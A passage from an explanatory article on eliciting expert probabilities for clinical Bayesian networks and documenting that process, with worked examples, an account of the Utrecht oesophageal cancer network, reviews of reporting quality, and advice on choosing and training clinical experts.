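# Eliciting probabilities from experts for clinical Bayesian networks, and documenting how it was done

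## What a clinical Bayesian network needs from experts

A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model that consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has one node for each variable, and arrows join variables that are directly related. In a clinical network, the variables are risk factors, diseases, test results, treatments and outcomes. When a clinician enters a patient's findings, the network uses the numbers in the tables to update the probabilities of the variables that are still unknown. Where hospital records and published studies cannot supply those numbers, the people building the network have to ask clinicians. Elicitation is the structured questioning that turns a clinician's judgement into a probability.

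### Nodes, tables and one update

Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues (2020), in *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development*, explain the basics of Bayesian networks with three nodes: smoking, lung cancer and the result of an X-ray. One arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer and another from lung cancer to the X-ray. Each node has states, the values it can take, such as smoker or non-smoker. Smoking is a parent of lung cancer because its arrow points to lung cancer, and lung cancer is its child.

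Every node has a conditional probability table, or CPT. Each row gives the probabilities of the node's states for one combination of its parents' states, so the entries in a row add up to one. Smoking has no parents and needs a single row, which gives the shares of smokers and non-smokers among the patients. Lung cancer needs one row for smokers and one for non-smokers. The X-ray needs one row for patients with cancer and one for patients without.

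Entering "smoker" raises the probability of lung cancer from 6.4% to 10%. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) shows that it also raises the probability of a positive X-ray, which depends on lung cancer in the same network, from 15.4% to 18.5%. Those percentages fit an X-ray table in which 95% of patients with cancer, and 10% of patients without it, have a positive result.

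Reasoning against the arrows, from the X-ray back to the disease, takes Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The bottom of the fraction, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not H is true:

P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)

P(H) is the prior probability, before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, after it. For a patient with a positive X-ray and an unknown smoking history, the prior probability of cancer is 0.064. The numerator is 0.064 × 0.95 = 0.0608. The denominator is that figure plus 0.936 × 0.10 = 0.0936 for patients without cancer, a total of 0.1544, the 15.4% given above. The posterior is 0.0608 / 0.1544, or 39%. If the patient turns out to smoke, the prior becomes 0.10 and the same calculation gives 51%.

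One doubtful cell in a table can determine whether the network makes a cancer look probable or improbable. If an expert had put the rate of positive X-rays in patients without cancer at 1% instead of 10%, the first patient's posterior would be 87%. At 30%, it would be 18%.

### How fast the tables grow

The number of entries in a CPT is the number of child states multiplied by the number of states of each parent. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, give the example of a three-state node with three three-state parents, whose CPT has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 entries. Adding a fourth three-state parent increases this to 243.

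Each row adds up to one, so its last entry follows from the others. In *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) therefore count only the free entries, multiplying the number of parent state combinations by one less than the number of child states. This gives 54 free entries in the smaller table and 162 in the larger. Counting all entries or only the free ones is fine, but the sizes of two networks are comparable only if both are counted the same way.

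The questions also get harder as their number grows. With four parents, every question asks the clinician to picture a patient with four stated characteristics at once, and the clinician will hardly ever have seen some of those combinations. This is why modellers often elicit a few rows and calculate the rest.

### An invented example

The following network is invented. Its numbers are not based on patient data and have no clinical authority. The network concerns adults who come into hospital with an infection, and its one child node is "deterioration within 48 hours".

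| Node | Role | States |
|---|---|---|
| Infection severity | parent | mild, moderate, severe |
| Frailty | parent | low, medium, high |
| Delay to treatment | parent | short, medium, long |
| Deterioration within 48 hours | child | none, moderate, severe |

The table has 27 rows, from the best case (mild infection, low frailty, short delay) to the worst (severe infection, high frailty, long delay). These rows contain 81 entries, of which 54 are free. Five clinicians, A to E, answer the questions. If each filled in the whole table, they would supply a total of 270 free numbers for a single node.

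A real project would first have to define the states precisely. "Moderate deterioration" is useless as a state until two clinicians looking at the same patient would agree on whether it applies.

### When the numbers have to come from experts

Most published clinical networks get their probabilities from data. In a scoping review of 123 papers from 2012 to 2018, Kyrimi and colleagues found that the probabilities came from knowledge alone, chiefly clinical expertise, in 5% and from knowledge and data together in 11%. Other fields use expert judgement far more. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 environmental risk models, of which 18 used experts without learning from data and another 41 combined the two. Where records are plentiful, there is little reason to ask experts. The cardiovascular network that Drury and colleagues use as a benchmark, for example, is based on 205,087 health assessments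 of Spanish workers.

The need to ask experts is clearest in rare diseases. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who run trials in rare diseases, describes a trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the arteries. A conventional design needed 513 patients, but the investigators expected to recruit 40. A Bayesian network for a disease this rare would face the same shortage of patients and have many more probabilities to estimate.

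Sometimes the available evidence comes from patients unlike those the network is meant for. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) note in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* that experts may then have to extrapolate from one population to another. This is harder than recalling their own cases, and a reader of the finished network would want to know which probabilities were extrapolated.

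Experts also have to supply probabilities for variables that nobody records. Wu, Mascaro and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia*, had data on 230 children in a Western Australian hospital. Their network includes "susceptibility to progression", the risk that a mild infection turns severe, which is a concept that doesn't appear in any chart. The tables of an unrecorded variable's child nodes can't be calculated from the data either, because nobody can count how often a finding occurs given a parent that is missing. In *Risk assessment for canine periodontal disease using a hybrid causal Bayesian network*, experts had to fill in the tables for nine nodes. Four were absent from the datasets, four had a parent among the missing nodes, and one had data too sparse to use.

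Sparse data can be worse than no data. *Constrained Adjusted Maximum a Posteriori Estimation of Bayesian Network Parameters* uses the example of a small network in which a brain tumour and raised serum calcium can each cause coma, with data on 20 hypothetical patients. All three patients with neither cause are in a coma, and none of the nine with both causes is. Estimates based only on these counts would give a coma probability of 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. Medical experts know that both causes make coma more likely, and priors derived from that knowledge put the two probabilities at 1% and 95%.

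Some missing probabilities are better taken from data than from experts. In the pancreatic cancer model of *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network*, the experts' pooled estimate for the proportion of male patients lay mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. A cancer registry could presumably provide that proportion, and the experts' time would be more useful for numbers that no registry holds.

### Mixing judgement with data

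A project can use different sources for different tables in the network. Wu and colleagues filled some tables from data and some from experts alone. For each of the rest, they started with the experts' table, gave it the weight of one data point, and updated it with patient data.

Such updating usually uses a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads belief over all the possible values of a row. It treats the expert's row as if it came from a group of imaginary patients. The size of that group, called the equivalent sample size, is the number of patients whose data would carry the same weight as the expert's judgement. *Learning Bayesian Networks* (2013), which takes the notion from a 1967 paper by Winkler, describes it as the number of cases the expert has in effect seen since starting from complete ignorance.

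Suppose clinician A, asked about one row of the invented example, answers 60% none, 30% moderate and 10% severe. The hospital then finds 20 patients who fit the row: 8 had no deterioration, 8 moderate and 4 severe. With an equivalent sample size of 10, clinician A's answer counts as 6, 3 and 1 patients. Adding the real ones gives 14, 11 and 5 out of 30. Other weights give other rows:

| Weight of clinician A's answer | None | Moderate | Severe |
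|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 20 patients alone) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 46.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 56.7% | 31.7% | 11.7% |

These are averages of the updated distribution. Drury and colleagues describe taking its peak instead, which gives slightly different figures. The choice of weight matters much more. At a weight of one, expert judgement has almost no effect on rows with a fair number of patients and fully determines rows with none, which is a sensible default when nobody has measured how accurate the experts are. At a weight of 100, the 20 real patients barely change the result. A published row that combines judgement and patient data is therefore hard to interpret unless the weight is reported with it.

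### The oesophageal cancer network

Researchers at Utrecht University faced nearly all of these shortages when they built a network for cancer of the oesophagus with two experts in gastrointestinal oncology, B.M.P. Aleman and B.G. Taal of the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The institute treated some 80 patients with the disease each year and chose their therapy by a standard protocol that used only a few prognostic factors. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) reports that 75% of the patients responded well and that one in four developed more or less serious complications from the treatment. The network was meant to help choose a therapy for the individual patient by using symptoms and test results to work out the likely stage of the cancer and the likely outcome of each treatment. The options ranged from removing the oesophagus, which may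 prolong life, to placing a prosthesis, which only makes swallowing easier.

The model's size depends on the date and on what one counts. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1999, reports over 70 nodes and almost 3,000 probabilities for the whole model. About 1,000 of these probabilities belonged to a 40-node part that covers the tumour's characteristics, its invasion of the oesophageal wall and its spread. By 2002 the whole model had more than 4,000 probabilities. The elicitation dealt with the 40-node part, for which the 2002 article gives exact counts of 39 variables and 900 probabilities, in 267 rows. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) gives 932 probabilities, perhaps because the team had added three variables for diagnostic tests while evaluating the model.

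The largest table, for the cancer's stage, has 144 entries. Stage is defined by the depth of invasion and the extent of spread, so every entry is 0 or 1 and experts don't need to estimate it. That leaves 756 of the 900 entries. The largest remaining table has 80 entries and covers what an ultrasound examination from inside the oesophagus shows about the depth of invasion.

The team looked for better sources than two people's judgement, but a thorough literature search found many probabilities and hardly any that fitted the network. Many were the reverse of what the network needed. For example, a paper might state that 70% of patients with oesophageal cancer smoke, while the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Converting one to the other also requires knowing how common the cancer and smoking are in the same population. Papers often reported how frequent a symptom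 was when its cause was present but not when it was absent, which is the figure that changed the result in the X-ray example from 18% to 87%. The search found no probabilities for intermediate disease states that no one can observe. Study populations were also often poorly described or too different from the Dutch patients.

The hospital's own records did not contain enough data because the disease is uncommon in the Netherlands. The team had usable records for 156 patients, dating from 1978 to 1985. Thirteen of the 39 variables did not appear in them, and no patients had certain combinations of findings, such as a small ulcerating tumour that does not encircle the oesophagus. The team could estimate 368 of the probabilities (41%) from the records, but many of these estimates were weak. For example, the estimated probability of severe weight loss in patients who could not swallow any food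 was 60%, based on five patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 100%.

For that 41%, the team could have combined records and judgement, but it kept the records for evaluation. This left some information unused, but it gave the team patients whose data had not been used to fill the tables. All the numbers therefore came from the two oncologists, who had little or no experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

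### Anchors, certainty and disagreement

The word "anchor" has three meanings in work on elicitation, and the 2002 article by van der Gaag and colleagues uses all three.

- A scale anchor is a word or number printed on a probability scale to help an expert place an answer, such as "fifty-fifty" near the 50.
- An anchor row is a table row that the experts answer directly and that the modeller uses to calculate other rows. In the main method that Blomaard and colleagues tested, the anchor rows are the best case and the worst case.
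- Anchoring bias is the tendency of an answer to stay too close to a number seen or thought of first. Jiang and colleagues expect it when a clinician estimates how patients do on one treatment and then how they do on another.

All three kinds of anchor can occur within a minute of each other. In the invented example, clinician A answers the best-case row by marking "no deterioration" at the printed word "probable", near 85. That word is a scale anchor, and the row is an anchor row. Anchoring bias occurs if clinician A then puts the next row at 80 mainly because 85 is still in mind.

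Certainty and disagreement are also easy to confuse. Certainty is how narrow a range of values one expert finds plausible, and an interval or a distribution can express it. Disagreement is how far apart different experts' answers are. For example, three clinicians might estimate the probability of severe deterioration in the worst-case row. Clinician A says 45% and would be surprised by anything outside 40% to 50%. Clinician B also says 45%, but finds anything from 20% to 70% plausible. Clinician C says 20%, with a range of 15% to 25%. A and B give the same estimate with different certainty, whereas C is as certain as A but disagrees with both. The three estimates average about 37%, which none of the clinicians gave and which shows neither their disagreement nor how certain each of them was.

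In *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*, experts estimated how likely infants with bronchiolitis were to need admission to hospital, with and without a drug treatment. Their estimates were centred on widely different values, and their intervals differed in width. After a group discussion, the pooled estimate showed more uncertainty about the size of the drug's benefit than before.

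An expert's uncertainty and disagreement between experts call for different responses. A wide interval suggests that the expert has seen few such patients, and more data would help. Two narrow intervals that do not overlap suggest that the experts see different patients, follow different practice or have read the question differently, and it is worth asking them which. *A Method for Estimating Resource Use and Costs*, an elicitation about melanoma care, pooled the answers with a method that allows for variation between experts, because practice may differ by region or centre. In the oesophageal network, the two oncologists discussed each question and marked a single agreed answer on the scale, so the marked scales do not show how certain each was or how far apart their initial views were.

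## Why the elicitation must be documented, and how often it is not

A critic can check a probability taken from patient records by counting the patients again. If the probability came from a clinician's judgement, the critic has only the account of who gave the number, which question they answered and what the modellers did with the answer.

The need for that account is clearest when a network makes mistakes. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (2023) describes a network built from clinicians' knowledge. It performed well on inflammatory conditions and space-occupying lesions, among others, but some of its results were wrong. The paper suggests that flaws in the elicitation or biases among the participating clinicians may be the cause. To find out which, and so whether to improve the questions or consult other clinicians, someone would need the original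 questions and each clinician's answers.

### What a paper should report

The fullest short statement of what to write down comes from the scoping review by Kyrimi and colleagues, a 2020 preprint that a journal published in 2021. They ask for a description detailed enough that others can repeat the elicitation. It should cover:

- how the experts gave their probabilities, for instance with graphs or anchors (presumably scale anchors)
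- the number of experts
- the time and resources the work took
- how the modellers dealt with differing answers
- how certain the numbers are
- the benefits and limitations of the method.

A separate recommendation asks for the complete probability tables. Each omission from the list protects the network from a particular criticism.

The way experts are asked for probabilities can shape their answers, but readers can't raise that objection if the method isn't reported. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, describe a comparison of two ways of asking experts for a distribution, in which one gave wider pooled distributions than the other. A reader who doesn't know which method a team used can't tell whether a narrow distribution reflects confident experts or the way the team asked them.

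If a paper doesn't report the number of experts, readers can't tell whether a whole table is one person's opinion. But the number alone doesn't tell them much. *Methods to elicit probability distributions from experts* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reviewed a set of elicitations that included one on bisphosphonate treatment after a fracture, where the experts belonged to the study team. A paper could report "three experts" and leave that out. The list doesn't mention how experts were chosen, although a repeatable description would surely have to include it.

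The time taken matters because tired or hurried people give worse answers. One team in the review by Soares and colleagues elicited 18 uncertain quantities in two hours, or just under seven minutes each, after two hours of training. At the same pace, the 54 free entries of the invented example would take each clinician six hours. If a paper reported that clinicians filled such a table in 40 minutes, readers would have good reason to distrust the answers. If a paper gives no time, readers can't judge whether the clinicians were hurried, and anyone who wants to repeat the work can't plan the time for it.

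A single combined figure can hide differences between experts' answers. A haemophilia study tried weighting its 19 experts by their performance on eight questions with known answers, and 17 of them received a weight of zero. The researchers were uncomfortable discarding so much information and did not use the weights in their main analysis. If they had, and had reported only that they combined the answers of 19 experts, readers would not have known that the result came from two. A consensus figure can also hide disagreement, as it may have in the oesophageal project.

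When a paper reports only point estimates, a critic can't tell whether some of them were guesses. Soares and colleagues mention an expert who wrote "I don't know, this isn't my area of research" beside probabilities given with extreme certainty. The team could see the contradiction only because it had collected a comment and a distribution as well as a best estimate.

Under the last item, benefits and limitations, authors can warn readers of a problem they would otherwise miss. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* (Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues, 2025) cites a kidney disease study whose experts received background reading before they answered. The reading included possible extrapolations of the survival data, and the study's authors acknowledged that these could have caused anchoring bias in the experts' first judgements.

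*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) gives an account of its elicitation that seems reasonable but leaves out a lot. Its three experts each had more than ten years of field experience in emergency medicine. Engineers interviewed them one by one and drafted the probability tables themselves, turning statements such as "almost always causes severe hemorrhage" into numbers. They then showed the model to the experts, who looked for gaps and challenged its assumptions, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand.

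This account of the process gives the number of experts, their background and the order of the work. It omits the probability used for "almost always", the hours spent, any disagreement among the three experts, and how certain they were. The most serious gap is the missing rule for turning words into probabilities. One engineer might read "almost always" as 90% and another as 99%, which changes the chance of no severe bleeding tenfold, and readers can't object to either number if they don't know which was used.

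### Two audits of Bayesian network papers

Kyrimi and colleagues based their recommendations on an audit of 123 papers that presented a genuine Bayesian network for a medical problem. They found these by searching health databases and screening 3,810 papers. According to the journal version, six reviewers read the papers, two to each, and two senior reviewers settled any differences. The reviewers graded descriptions of the process on a five-step scale from "none" to "repeatable". In 48% of the papers, the steps for developing and validating the network were missing or only implied.

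Only three of the 123 papers described the elicitation of probabilities in depth, but most of the networks had no such elicitation to describe. About 15% of the papers that stated a source for their probabilities used knowledge for at least some of them. That would be about 18 papers if all 123 had stated a source, so roughly one in six of the papers that used knowledge described the elicitation in depth. About two-thirds of the papers that used knowledge did not describe how they obtained the numbers.

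Papers that learned their probabilities from data did no better, as about two-thirds of them also left the process undescribed. Poor reporting is therefore common throughout this literature, not only in papers that rely on experts. It does more harm in elicitation, because a reader can often guess how a team counted patients but not how it questioned a clinician.

Every network has tables, but complete tables were available in only seven of the 123 papers. None of those seven is among the three that described their elicitation in depth, so no paper in the sample let a reader compare a full set of elicited probabilities with a detailed account of where they came from. *Bayesian Network Models of Causal Interventions in Healthcare Decision Making* (2022) also notes a lack of public models and datasets, and attributes it to privacy concerns and to organisations not sharing the data they own.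 Those are weak reasons for withholding an elicited table, which contains no patient's data. Clinicians may not want their names printed beside their answers, but a paper can identify them by letters such as A to E instead.

Kyrimi and colleagues found that papers written jointly by decision scientists and clinicians tended to be more repeatable than papers by either group alone. Clinicians writing alone usually described the disease well but the modelling vaguely. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their grades were subjective, and their audit includes no papers published after 2018.

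In a newer and much smaller audit, *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) tried out a reporting questionnaire on 15 papers. Five came from the set they had used to design it, which included some of their own work. The other ten covered subjects such as forest fires, shipping accidents and chronic lung disease. Three of the authors read five papers each, spending 20 to 30 minutes on each paper.

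Only six of the 15 papers elicited probabilities from experts. Three of the six described the procedure, three gave the number of experts, and four gave some details of their expertise. "About half" is a fair summary, but with only six papers, one more or one fewer paper describing the procedure would change the share by 17 percentage points. Ten papers used experts to decide which arrows to draw. Seven of those described how, and four gave the number of experts.

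Twelve of the 15 papers provided their probabilities in some form, while Barons and colleagues found seven complete sets in 123 papers. The two figures aren't really comparable, because "some form" is a looser standard than a complete set, and few of the networks Barons and colleagues examined were clinical.

### Reviews of other health models

Much more evidence comes from models built for health technology assessment, which health systems use to decide which treatments to pay for. Modellers in this field also ask clinicians for probabilities when data are lacking, though usually for only a few per model. Grigore and colleagues reviewed 14 such studies, and Soares and colleagues updated that review to cover 21. *The use of expert elicitation among computational modeling studies in health research* (Cadham, Knoll and colleagues, 2022) had a broader scope and included 152 studies, most of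 them cost-effectiveness analyses.

Three later reviews cover more recent work. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, looked at 41 publications on clinical trials. Forsyth and colleagues found six studies that elicited long-term survival, plus four appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. Uttley, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Expert opinion in decision-making*, judged whether 23 health technology assessment studies described their methods well enough for others to replicate them.

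| Review | Sample | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grigore and colleagues | 14 studies | number of experts in 3; how they were selected in 7 |
| Soares and colleagues | 21 studies | method of combining answers in 3; recruitment rates in all |
| Cadham and colleagues | 152 studies | adequate detail in 112, of which 47 had no information on method |
| Morgan and colleagues | 41 publications | any mention of training the experts in 19 |
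| Forsyth and colleagues | 6 studies, 4 appraisals | conflicts of interest in all 6 studies; selection of experts in all 4 appraisals |
| Uttley and colleagues | 23 studies | replicable detail in 5; part of it in most others |

Most of these counts probably overstate how well elicitation is reported. Grigore and colleagues excluded studies that did not describe their elicitation method, and Morgan and colleagues required enough detail for a reader to understand the method and possibly reproduce it. Uttley and colleagues considered only studies that mentioned expert input in the title, and those studies' authors presumably cared about it more than most. The samples also overlap, so the counts should not be added together.

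Cadham and colleagues' sample is the closest to ordinary practice, because they included studies that merely stated that they had used expert opinion. Nearly three-quarters of the sample did only that. The 40 studies with a formal elicitation scored on average 9 out of 16 for reporting quality, and 20 of them did not report how they had selected their experts, according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist. *Modelling in economic evaluation of mental health prevention*, a 2022 review, found a similar pattern. Of the 13 studies that stated that they used expert opinion, four described how they got it.

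None of the 21 studies in the review by Soares and colleagues made clear how many questions experts had left blank. Reporting missing answers can show that fewer experts contributed than were recruited. In an appraisal of a leukaemia treatment described by Forsyth and colleagues, the company recruited six clinicians, but technical problems meant that only five gave individual judgements. The gaps could be much more uneven in a Bayesian network. If clinicians skip the rows that describe patients they have never seen, some rows in a table credited to five people may come from only one or two.

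Documentation may be improving. Uttley and colleagues gave three studies, from 2019, 2022 and 2023, an unqualified "yes" for replicability, and noted detailed documentation in a fourth, from 2020. The 2019 study, on ultrasound screening for kidney cancer, included its full elicitation exercise, training material and evidence dossier in an appendix. Most journals don't have room for that much material in an article, but it fits easily in an appendix. Three of the weaker studies left out the questionnaire itself.

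### Whether anyone can replicate an expert's judgement

Some people doubt that documentation can achieve much, because expertise is personal. In the oesophageal project, another pair of oncologists would have had different experience and given different numbers, even if they had carefully followed the same instructions. Barons and colleagues partly agree, writing that expertise is often unique and that this can make reproduction much more difficult.

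The objection conflates several meanings of replication. Barons and colleagues take two of them from Odd Erik Gundersen. A study is "outcome reproducible" if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and "analysis reproducible" if others can repeat the process and analysis that led to the result. Barons and colleagues argue that, because a Bayesian network may have thousands of parameters, the sensible aim is usually analysis reproducibility, along with reproducing the network's main qualitative conclusions.

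Readers can also recalculate the published rows of an elicited table from the experts' individual answers. This simpler check needs no new experts, and it would catch a typing error or an average that left somebody out. Other researchers can also repeat the procedure with new clinicians if the questions, the training and the rule for combining answers were recorded. The objection that the original experts are unique is only a reason not to expect the same numbers from the new clinicians.

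Documentation helps explain why two panels disagree. Suppose a second panel puts the worst-case row of the invented example at 55% where the first put it at 37%. If both panels answered the same question in the same way, the difference probably lies in the clinicians or the patients they see, which is worth knowing before another hospital uses the network. If nobody knows what the first panel was asked, the difference could also come from how the probabilities were elicited.

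Still, a procedure that anyone can repeat is a poor basis for treating patients if it gives very different numbers each time. The evidence that a second panel would agree with the first is weak. Barons and colleagues write that, in their experience, panels with the same number of experts and the same balance of expertise frequently produce similar descriptions of a system, but they give no data for this. Such a description also mostly covers which variables affect which, and two panels could draw the same arrows but fill in the probability tables quite differently.

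Three of the research groups reviewed by Soares and colleagues examined the effect of using individual experts' beliefs, and found that both the results and the decisions that followed varied from expert to expert. Most teams in the review expected wide variation because their experts drew on different patient populations.

Panels should agree better than individuals do, since high and low answers partly cancel out. If two panels of *n* clinicians are random draws from the same pool, and individual answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the two panels' averages has a standard deviation of

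*s* × √(2/*n*)

In the invented example, three clinicians put the probability of severe deterioration at 45%, 45% and 20%, which gives an *s* of about 14 percentage points. For two panels of five, the formula gives about 9 points. This figure is rough because *s* is estimated from only three answers. It is also probably too low for a panel at another hospital, because colleagues tend to share patients and habits. A reader can calculate the figure only if the paper reports the individual answers.

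A difference of 9 points is harmless in some rows and serious in others, such as the row for patients without cancer in the X-ray example.

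## Choosing the experts and budgeting their time

A project that takes its probabilities from clinicians has to decide which clinicians to ask, how many, and how much of their time to budget. These decisions depend on which tables need filling, so it makes sense to wait until the modellers have drawn the graph.

### Who counts as an expert

Clinicians usually know far more about patients than about probability. Bojke and colleagues distinguish substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, from normative expertise, which is skill with probability. For health technology assessment, they recommend choosing people for their substantive expertise, because training can teach them how to express what they know. Some questions also need adaptive skill, the ability to apply experience of one group of patients to another, but it is not clear how to measure this skill.

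Different tables in a network require different expertise. In the oesophageal network, the table for ultrasound findings requires someone who has seen many such examinations, while a table of treatment complications requires someone who follows patients after treatment. It helps to write down, for each table, what a person must have seen to answer. In the invented example, the criterion for the deterioration table might be "has looked after at least 50 adults admitted with an infection in the past two years".

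Criteria like this are easy to check, but they are little help in predicting who will answer well. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Burgman and others in which publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compared five widely used protocols and found that none gave much detail on how to recruit experts. They add that very little is known about what makes a good expert. The criteria are therefore better for excluding people without the relevant experience than for ranking everyone else.

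Direct experience of the patients matters more for estimating probabilities than for deciding where a network's arrows go. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, consulted 35 experts in 2020, most of them in Australia, which had few cases. Many had hardly treated the disease. The team considered their expertise adequate because the task was to interpret the literature and say which processes cause which. The same experts would have had much less basis for estimating what percentage of patients with a given set of findings would need intensive care.

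### Recruiting for variety

Asking one clinician to suggest others is the easiest way to find experts, but Bojke and colleagues warn that it may produce a panel of similar people. They suggest identifying experts by their research or known experience, or with a profile matrix, a grid of the backgrounds the panel should cover. For the invented example, the grid could have specialties down the side and hospitals along the top. Intensive care doctors mostly see infected patients who have already deteriorated, so a panel of only these doctors would probably overestimate the risk.

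Volunteers can also differ from the clinicians who decline. Jiang and colleagues point out that people eager to take part may have stronger opinions for or against a treatment. They recommend recording why each expert declined, so the team can judge whether the reasons might be related to the answers. They also mention a trial in childhood bone inflammation whose investigators selected experts at random. Random selection requires more willing experts than most projects can find.

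Response rates vary a lot. *EXPLICIT*, a feasibility study of elicitation by email and in person, used general practitioners as its experts because there are so many of them. Invitations through research networks and training centres in Devon brought few responses, so the researchers turned to snowballing, in which participants recruit others. They allowed six months to find 12 people for each of two groups. In *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, a study of Crohn's disease, 11 of the 12 British clinicians approached were available for a workshop. The researchers had chosen them partly because they had worked on relevant projects and guidelines. Such people are well informed and easy to find, but they may have learned the same things from one another.

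Bojke and colleagues recommend asking every expert to declare personal and financial interests. They doubt that an entirely unbiased expert exists, so they also advise recruiting people with a range of viewpoints. In a clinical network, the relevant interest may be professional rather than financial, since a surgeon who estimates the complication rate of an operation is partly estimating the quality of their own work.

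They also want experts from outside the team that designed the elicitation. This is harder for a Bayesian network, because the clinicians who helped to draw the graph understand its nodes best. The two oncologists in the oesophageal project helped to build the graph, supplied the probabilities and co-wrote the paper on the method. A reasonable compromise is to include some clinicians who did not work on the graph. Mascaro and colleagues did something similar when they held 11 follow-up meetings to review models from their workshops. In ten of the meetings, they brought in experts who had not helped to develop the model.

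The team should record how many people it invited, how many accepted and how many finished. In the invented example, suppose it invited 14 clinicians. Eight accepted, one withdrew before the training, two left after it, and five finished. A register of those five might look like this:

| Clinician | Specialty | Hospital | Years in specialty | Tables answered | Declared interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
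| A | emergency medicine | 1 | 14 | deterioration, delay | none |
| B | geriatrics | 1 | 22 | deterioration, frailty | none |
| C | intensive care | 1 | 9 | deterioration | helped draw the graph |
| D | emergency medicine | 2 | 6 | deterioration, delay | none |
| E | infectious diseases | 2 | 17 | deterioration, frailty | paid adviser to a test maker |

The column for tables matters most to a critic because it shows, here, that only two of the five experts answered the frailty table. If some experts skip rows, the register should also record how many rows each one answered.

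The record should also cover the people who run the elicitation. Jiang and colleagues list four roles: a problem owner, who decides what to ask and recruits the experts; a coordinator; a facilitator, who runs the sessions; and an analyst, who processes the answers. Two people can fill all four roles between them. Mascaro and colleagues also had coordinators who knew some medicine and some modelling and translated between the medical experts and the modellers.

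### Training the clinicians and piloting the questions

Bojke and colleagues describe the core of training as explaining the task to the experts, outlining the process and the questions, and giving them some practice. The evidence that training works is weak. They found some suggestions in the literature that it reduces overconfidence and anchoring bias, but little of this comes from health care.

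Among the clinical trial publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed, 12 of 14 on rare diseases reported training the experts, compared with 10 of 27 on other conditions. Some teams taught probability or the elicitation method, and others gave the experts a dossier of evidence about the disease. Experts may not read a dossier sent in advance, and some may treat the elicitation as a test in which they have to match the published figures. To address the second problem, one team told its experts that it wanted their own opinions, which might differ from the evidence for many reasons.

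A practice question does not have to be medical. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking for the temperature at noon the next day, which has the advantage that everyone soon learns the answer.

A useful second exercise covers conditional probabilities, which fill a network's tables but don't come up in a question about temperature. The experts estimate the probability of a positive X-ray in a patient with lung cancer, then the probability of lung cancer in a patient with a positive X-ray. Clinicians who give the same number for both need more practice before they fill in a table.

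All the guidelines that Bojke and colleagues reviewed recommend piloting the questions on a few experts and revising them. Incoherent answers may mean that a question needs rewording. Jiang and colleagues also propose asking two independent specialists to check that the questions are clear, then rehearsing the whole session with one expert.

Before their early workshops, Mascaro and colleagues sent experts surveys on points where the literature disagreed, but the experts often felt that the answers depended on details the questions left out. The team replaced the surveys with background reading and raised the issues in the meetings, where experts could ask what a question meant.

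A pilot also shows how long the work will take. If a pilot clinician in the invented example needs 20 minutes for eight rows of the deterioration table, all 27 rows will take about 68 minutes, not allowing for tiredness. If that is too long, the team can shorten the task before the panel loses patience. The record should state what the team changed after the pilot and whether the pilot answers went into the final tables.

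### How many experts

Bojke and colleagues report that 16 guidelines agree on 5 to 10 experts, but Jiang and colleagues give 10 to 20 for IDEA, which is one of the 16. IDEA is a protocol in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* cites recommendations of at least four, three to five, and six to twelve, and reports a target of eight. The Crohn's disease study cites a suggestion of about five to eight from the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a widely used protocol.

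Little evidence supports any of these numbers. Bojke and colleagues treated agreement among guidelines as best practice, and they found little empirical support for almost all choices of method. The case for an upper limit is largely practical. Morgan and colleagues note that large panels are difficult to manage, which may lower the quality of each person's answers. They also cite an argument that the benefit of adding experts declines beyond 12. Most of the trial publications they reviewed gave little or no reason for the number of experts used.

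Some projects have to use fewer experts. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures* used three because few people knew the subject, and argues that three can be enough if they have the right expertise. It describes relying on a single expert as bad practice, though often necessary when time is short.

### Why each extra expert adds less

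Experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers does not remove those mistakes.

Suppose each of *n* experts gives the true value plus an error. Every error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², divided by *n*²:

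σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

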